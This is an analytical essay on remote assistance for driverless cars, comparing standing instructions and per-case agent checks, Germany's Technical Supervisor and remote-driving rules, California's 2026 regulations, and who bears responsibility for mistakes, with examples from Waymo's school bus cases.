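Standing instructions are most useful when mistakes have minor consequences or agents are slow. When a mistake could kill someone, an instruction that lets a car proceed has to be almost as accurate as an agent, even when agents have a long backlog. These comparisons are averages, so they leave out the danger that one bad instruction will affect the whole fleet on the same evening.

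An instruction to stay stopped is different because a mistaken one mostly causes delay. Waymo's recall remedy is an instruction of this kind. Waymo decided once that staying stopped for a loading school bus takes priority over keeping out of the way, and every car now applies that rule. The weakness in January was that a single "No" from an agent was enough to release the car.

The same reasoning suggests how to handle some other common questions.

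| Question | Suggested way to settle it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has this district lost power? | Standing instruction | The answer holds for many cars, and each car still checks for traffic |
| Which lane do these cones close? | One fresh look, shared with nearby cars for a short time | The answer is local, and workers may move the cones |
| Is this officer waving the car through? | A fresh look each time | The answer may change within seconds |
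| Can the car pass a school bus with its signals on? | Standing instruction to wait | Waiting is cheap, and a mistake could kill a child |
| Is a bus that hasn't moved for several minutes just parked? | Two agents, with a default of waiting | A wrong answer releases the car from a safe stop |
| Is there room to clear the railway crossing? | Standing instruction to wait before the barrier unless there is room beyond the tracks | There may be no time to ask once the car is on the crossing |
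| Is the cabin clean? | Any available agent | A mistake costs only time or money |

A second opinion is most useful when one possible mistake is much worse than the other. If an agent wrongly says that a bus is loading, the car waits a little longer, so one agent's "yes" is enough. If an agent wrongly says that the bus is not loading, a child could die, so it makes sense to require a second agent to confirm a "no" before the car moves.

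The second agent helps less when both tend to make the same mistakes. If each is wrong once in 200 answers and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong only once in 40,000. If a tenth of each agent's mistakes come from a camera view poor enough to fool anyone, both will be wrong about once in 1,900 answers. With a loss of a million seconds each time both are wrong, the expected loss is still over 500 seconds per decision, compared with 60 for waiting until the bus has finished loading, so even two agents shouldn't overrule a car that detects extended stop arms.

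A second source of evidence would be better than a second person looking at the same video. Koopman mentions that online apps track school buses. If the tracking data showed the bus was partway through its morning route, an agent who thought it was parked would have good reason to look again.

Koopman suggests using this data to keep driverless cars away from school buses altogether. The Austin school district sought a broader restriction in 2025, asking Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until its cars could obey the law. Waymo refused, according to Shepardson.

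Waymo has a reasonable argument against a broad halt. It told Senator Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers did in the same areas. If a halt at school times led passengers to switch to human-driven cars, it could cause some crashes while preventing others. But a serious-injury rate across all driving doesn't show that the cars are safe around school buses. Koopman's rough estimate is that they broke school bus laws perhaps ten times as often as human drivers.

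Routing around the buses would avoid most of this conflict, since the cars could still carry passengers. Suppose the detour takes two minutes, waiting for the bus takes one, and each wrongful pass counts as a loss of a million seconds. The detour is then the better choice if cars wrongly pass more than about one bus in 17,000. The school districts' figures include violations but not the number of buses that Waymo's cars stopped for correctly, so outsiders can't tell whether the company's rate is above that threshold.

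Waymo seems to have accepted a restriction of this kind at railway crossings. After the near miss in Austin, it paused some routes with crossings, according to MotorBiscuit's *Waymo Pauses Railroad Crossings After Heart-Stopping Texas Train Near-Miss*. The detours make some trips longer, but they avoid situations in which an agent would have to get a car off the tracks.

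## What the rules let a remote human do

German law gives a remote human a defined role in a driverless journey without making that person the driver. The Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) calls this person the Technical Supervisor, a role Parliament created in 2021 for vehicles at roughly Level 4. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport summarised the approach as "No driver" and "No remote driving" in *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024).

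### Germany's Technical Supervisor

Suppose a fallen branch blocks a driverless shuttle bus in a German town, and the only way past is across a solid line. Crossing the line would break a traffic rule, so the shuttle must first enter a minimal risk condition: it stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights. It then proposes one or more manoeuvres and sends the Supervisor data about the scene. The Supervisor may release a manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. Once it is released, the shuttle carries out the manoeuvre without further help.

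The shuttle stops before it sends a request, so it stays where it is if nobody answers. It must also enter a minimal risk condition if its connection to the Supervisor breaks or an intruder gains access to it.

The Supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre when some other problem leaves the vehicle unable to manage alone. The vehicle must check the manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger anyone. Under the act, breaking a traffic rule is not in itself a ground for refusal, which makes sense because the Supervisor's job is often to permit exceptions to those rules.

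Under the condition about adequate data, an agent in the Austin school bus case who couldn't see the bus's signals clearly would have had a legal reason not to let the car go.

The rule about lost connections would require every driverless vehicle in a city to stop if the mobile network failed across that city, even a vehicle that had received a good standing instruction an hour earlier.

The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the ordinance that sets out the detailed rules, requires the Supervisor to investigate why a stopped vehicle entered a minimal risk condition, and whether it needed to, before ending that condition. The Supervisor must also document the result. Waymo's cars made roughly 1,500 long stops during the San Francisco blackout, and investigating that many at one minute each would take 25 hours of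 staff time. If a stopped vehicle endangers or obstructs traffic, the operator must get it off the road immediately and can investigate afterwards from stored data.

A Supervisor needs a degree or a state technician's certificate in mechanical, automotive, electrical or aerospace engineering, training from the vehicle's maker, and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. These requirements look far stricter than any the US companies set. The Supervisor may delegate work to helpers, who need three years' experience in transport or the motor trade and yearly training that ends with a practical test on simulated faults. Helpers with a suitable driving licence can release manoeuvres. A German control room could therefore have one engineer and many helpers without engineering degrees.

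According to the Library of Congress (2021), the vehicle's registered keeper must also buy additional liability insurance for the Supervisor and store the number and times of released manoeuvres, the transmission delay, and any commands or information sent to the vehicle from outside. The Federal Motor Transport Authority can collect these data to oversee safe operation, so German officials can find out how often vehicles need a release. US companies refused to give Senator Markey the comparable figure.

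### Germany's separate rules for remote driving

In 2023, Schrank and colleagues described remote assistance as the only form of remote operation that German law permitted on public roads. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025) also allows remote driving in approved areas, from 1 December 2025 until the end of November 2030.

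A remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver for as long as they control it or have a duty to control it. They must be at least 21, work for the vehicle's keeper, and have held a European Union, European Economic Area or Swiss licence for three years without a break, but they don't need an engineering degree. They must be physically in Germany and may drive only one vehicle at a time.

The ordinance also limits delay. The time from the camera to the remote driver's screen, plus the time from the controls to the vehicle's steering or brakes, should not exceed 0.2 seconds. If it does, the remote driver has to slow down until the vehicle travels no further during the delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds. For a vehicle travelling at speed $v$ with a total delay of $t$ seconds, the adjusted speed is

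$$v_{\text{adjusted}} = v \times \frac{0.2}{t}$$

A vehicle travelling at 50 km/h has to slow to 40 km/h if the delay is 0.25 seconds. Waymo doesn't use remote driving, but the same formula can be applied to its delays. Its figure of 150 milliseconds each way for US centres gives 33 km/h, and its figure of 250 milliseconds each way for centres abroad gives 20 km/h. The true speeds would be lower, because the German measure includes time in the camera, screen and vehicle as well as on the network.

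The Road Traffic Act sets no such number for a Technical Supervisor, but it requires a sufficiently stable connection and enough warning for the Supervisor to respond. The difference makes sense because a vehicle that has already stopped can wait for an answer, unlike a moving vehicle under remote control.

### California's rules and the industry's own standard

On 28 April 2026, California adopted regulations that the California State Assembly (2026) described as the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the regulations set licensing, permit and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants. California thus accepts remote driving as a separate role, as Germany now does.

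Some companies had described how they complied with the state's requirements before the update. Nuro told Senator Markey in a letter that the DMV reviews the company's California-based remote assistants and adds them to its permits. Zoox wrote that its training conformed to the state's testing rules.

The new regulations also clarify who must respond when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Since 1 July 2026, police who see an alleged violation have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The notice goes to the manufacturer whether the mistake came from the software or a remote agent. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, or the places, speeds and weather in which it operates.

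In the United States, most detailed guidance on remote assistance comes from industry. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, whose members include Aurora, published a best practice in 2023. Interiano wrote that Aurora led the effort to create clear definitions. Like SAE International's definitions, the best practice limits a remote assistant to giving the automated driving system information or advice. It also covers training and how assistants should respond to the event that triggered a request.

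In 2025, Waymo had the certification organisation TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance against this best practice. By Waymo's account, the auditors spent several days at one of its facilities, examined training, daily operations and cybersecurity, and checked whether the agents' work counted as remote assistance or remote driving. They concluded that Waymo's policies and practices followed the best practice. Waymo believes it was the first company to undergo such an audit.

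An outside audit is better evidence than the company's word, but it mostly shows that Waymo has sound procedures and follows them. Waymo did not report how often agents answer correctly or how often cars reject a wrong answer. The audit also took place before the agent's mistake in Austin in January 2026.

### Overseas agents and the federal position

In its March 2026 findings, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey concluded that no federal standards govern remote assistance. Zoox is a partial exception because it operates under a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and attaches training and reporting requirements to it. The other six companies described no comparable federal conditions.

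Without a common standard, the companies set their own requirements for agents:

| Company | Where agents work | Driving licence | Other requirements or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About half in Arizona and Michigan, half in the Philippines | Local licence | Five years' clean record, and a test for each type of task |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US licence for at least three years | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training |
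| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US licence | Five years' driving history |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US licence | Experience of remote operations |
| Motional | Nevada | US licence, with a few exceptions for disability | About 60 days' training |
| Nuro | United States | US licence | Clean driving record |
| Zoox | United States | US licence | Computer and communication skills |

The senator's office objected most strongly to Waymo's centres in the Philippines. It was concerned that transmission takes longer, that foreign laws might weaken data protection, and that a Philippine licence is no substitute for passing a US driving test. Waymo replied that its overseas agents learn local road rules, need good English and a clean driving record, and retrain every six months. It also cited encrypted connections and restricted accounts as security measures.

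A driving licence is weak evidence that someone can do this job. A person who learned to drive in Michigan may never have studied Texas traffic law, and passing a driving test doesn't show that someone can recognise a bus's signals on video. Waymo's certification for each type of task is closer to the work itself. But the company has not published agents' error rates, so outsiders can't compare its Philippine centres with its American ones. A rule requiring companies to publish error rates by centre and type of question would be more useful than a rule about licences.

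Jurisdiction is a better argument for keeping agents in the country. After a serious crash, American investigators can compel a witness in Michigan to give evidence more easily than one in Manila. Waymo already keeps its collision team in the United States, but an agent abroad could still give the answer that leads to a crash.

On 31 March, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance across the industry. His request was more moderate than some of his public criticism, since he accepted that remote agents "are not inherently unsafe" and might be an important safeguard. The same day, his office said he would soon introduce a bill setting standards for agents' location and qualifications, transmission delay and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into Waymo's school bus recall is narrower and covers remote agents only where their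 answers contributed to the problem.

### Who is driving

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo said that its vehicle is "always in charge of the dynamic driving task" and that a remote agent's advice is "just one additional input". Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argued that neither statement rules out the agent being a driver. A system can be in charge of a task while a human performs part of it. The accelerator pedal in a modern car is only one of the inputs a computer uses to set power at the wheels, yet the person pressing it is driving.

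His example is an agent who tells the car what colour a traffic light is, which he says happened in a reported Waymo mishap. In his view, that agent is completing the dynamic driving task and is therefore a driver. He suggests that a Waymo car might drop to Level 2, where a human and the system share the driving, for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help.

Koopman also challenged Waymo to produce a legally binding written statement that its agents are not drivers. Two weeks later, Waymo wrote to the senator that its agents "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", though the letter may not be legally binding.

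He is right that being in charge of a task differs from performing all of it. Under SAE International's definitions, recognising a red light is part of the dynamic driving task. But so is recognising the empty bag in SAE's example of remote assistance, and SAE doesn't count the person who does that as a driver. So recognising one thing for the vehicle can't be enough to make someone a driver under those definitions.

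Level 2 is also a poor description of what happened in Austin, because nobody was supervising the car. At Level 2, a human watches the road throughout and is ready to take over at once. The Waymo agent answered one question and had no brake pedal.

The ability to reject an input doesn't determine who is driving. This weakens the companies' argument that an agent isn't driving because the ADS can reject the agent's advice. Many ordinary cars can brake automatically while the driver is pressing the accelerator, and the person at the wheel is still the driver. Some remote-driving systems also override commands that would cause a collision.

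The German remote-driving ordinance offers a better test, under which the driver is whoever has a duty to control the vehicle at that moment. A Waymo agent has no such duty, because the automated driving system must drive safely whether or not the agent answers. A Tesla employee who takes direct control has that duty and would be the driver. The test also works when someone fails to act, because a remote driver who looks away from the screen still has the duty to control the vehicle.

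The law can give a person duties without treating them as the driver. In Germany, for example, the Technical Supervisor must assess a manoeuvre before releasing it. Setting duties this way seems better than arguing over the word "driver". Koopman also thinks the important question is whether the robotaxi and its remote assistant are acceptably safe together.

### Who answers for a standing instruction

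Suppose a supervisor in Arizona marks a district as having no power, and 3,000 cars then stop requesting confirmation at dark signals there. If one additional input makes someone a driver, the supervisor is driving 3,000 cars, most of which they will never see. An engineer who updates the fleet's software might be driving them too. Calling someone a driver would then convey almost nothing about what they did or should have done.

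The companies' argument is more convincing as a description of how the cars drive than as a way to assign responsibility. Each car still judges gaps in traffic for itself and can stop for a pedestrian. But if the ADS is "the only driver and operator of the vehicle", as Nuro says, nobody is responsible for a bad instruction, because software can't pay a fine or compensate a victim.

Standing instructions fit awkwardly with German law. The Supervisor releases a manoeuvre only after a vehicle has displayed it and supplied data about the situation, which can't happen for junctions the vehicles haven't reached. A standing permission to cross solid lines around fallen branches would therefore be hard to justify. Telling vehicles that a district has lost power should be easier to justify, provided they then follow the ordinary traffic rules.

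The German ordinance also requires official approval before anyone uses a vehicle that has changed since its original approval. If officials treated each standing instruction as a change to the vehicle, approval would probably come long after the power was back. Officials could instead approve types of instruction in advance, with limits on area, duration and permitted behaviour. The operator could then activate one within minutes. Because the keeper must store information sent to the vehicle, every car's data would include a record of the instruction.

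California's noncompliance notices rightly put responsibility on the manufacturer, because it chooses who may issue an instruction, how to test it and when it expires. Making one supervisor personally liable for thousands of crossings would also discourage anyone from issuing an instruction during a blackout, when the fleet needs it most. The supervisor should still answer to the company for carelessness.

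However, officers can issue notices only for violations they observe. If a faulty instruction caused 1,000 violations in an evening and police saw one in 100, the manufacturer would receive ten notices, which might look like ten separate lapses. The DMV can restrict a whole fleet, which is a better response to a mistake that affects many vehicles, but officials first have to know that the violations had the same cause.

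Federal recalls treat a shared fault as one problem, as Waymo's 2025 school bus recall did. But a recall takes weeks, and an instruction about dark traffic signals might last six hours, so it could expire before regulators noticed a problem.

Companies should therefore record who issued each standing instruction, which cars received it and when it ended, and report any instruction that led to violations or blocked roads. Rules about agents' location, licences and transmission delay would do little to prevent bad instructions, because a well-qualified supervisor in Arizona with a fast connection can still send one.

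Responsibility has to be split when the instruction comes from outside the company, as with California's emergency geofencing messages. The official who sends the message should be responsible for choosing the right streets and duration, and the company for delivering it to its cars on time.
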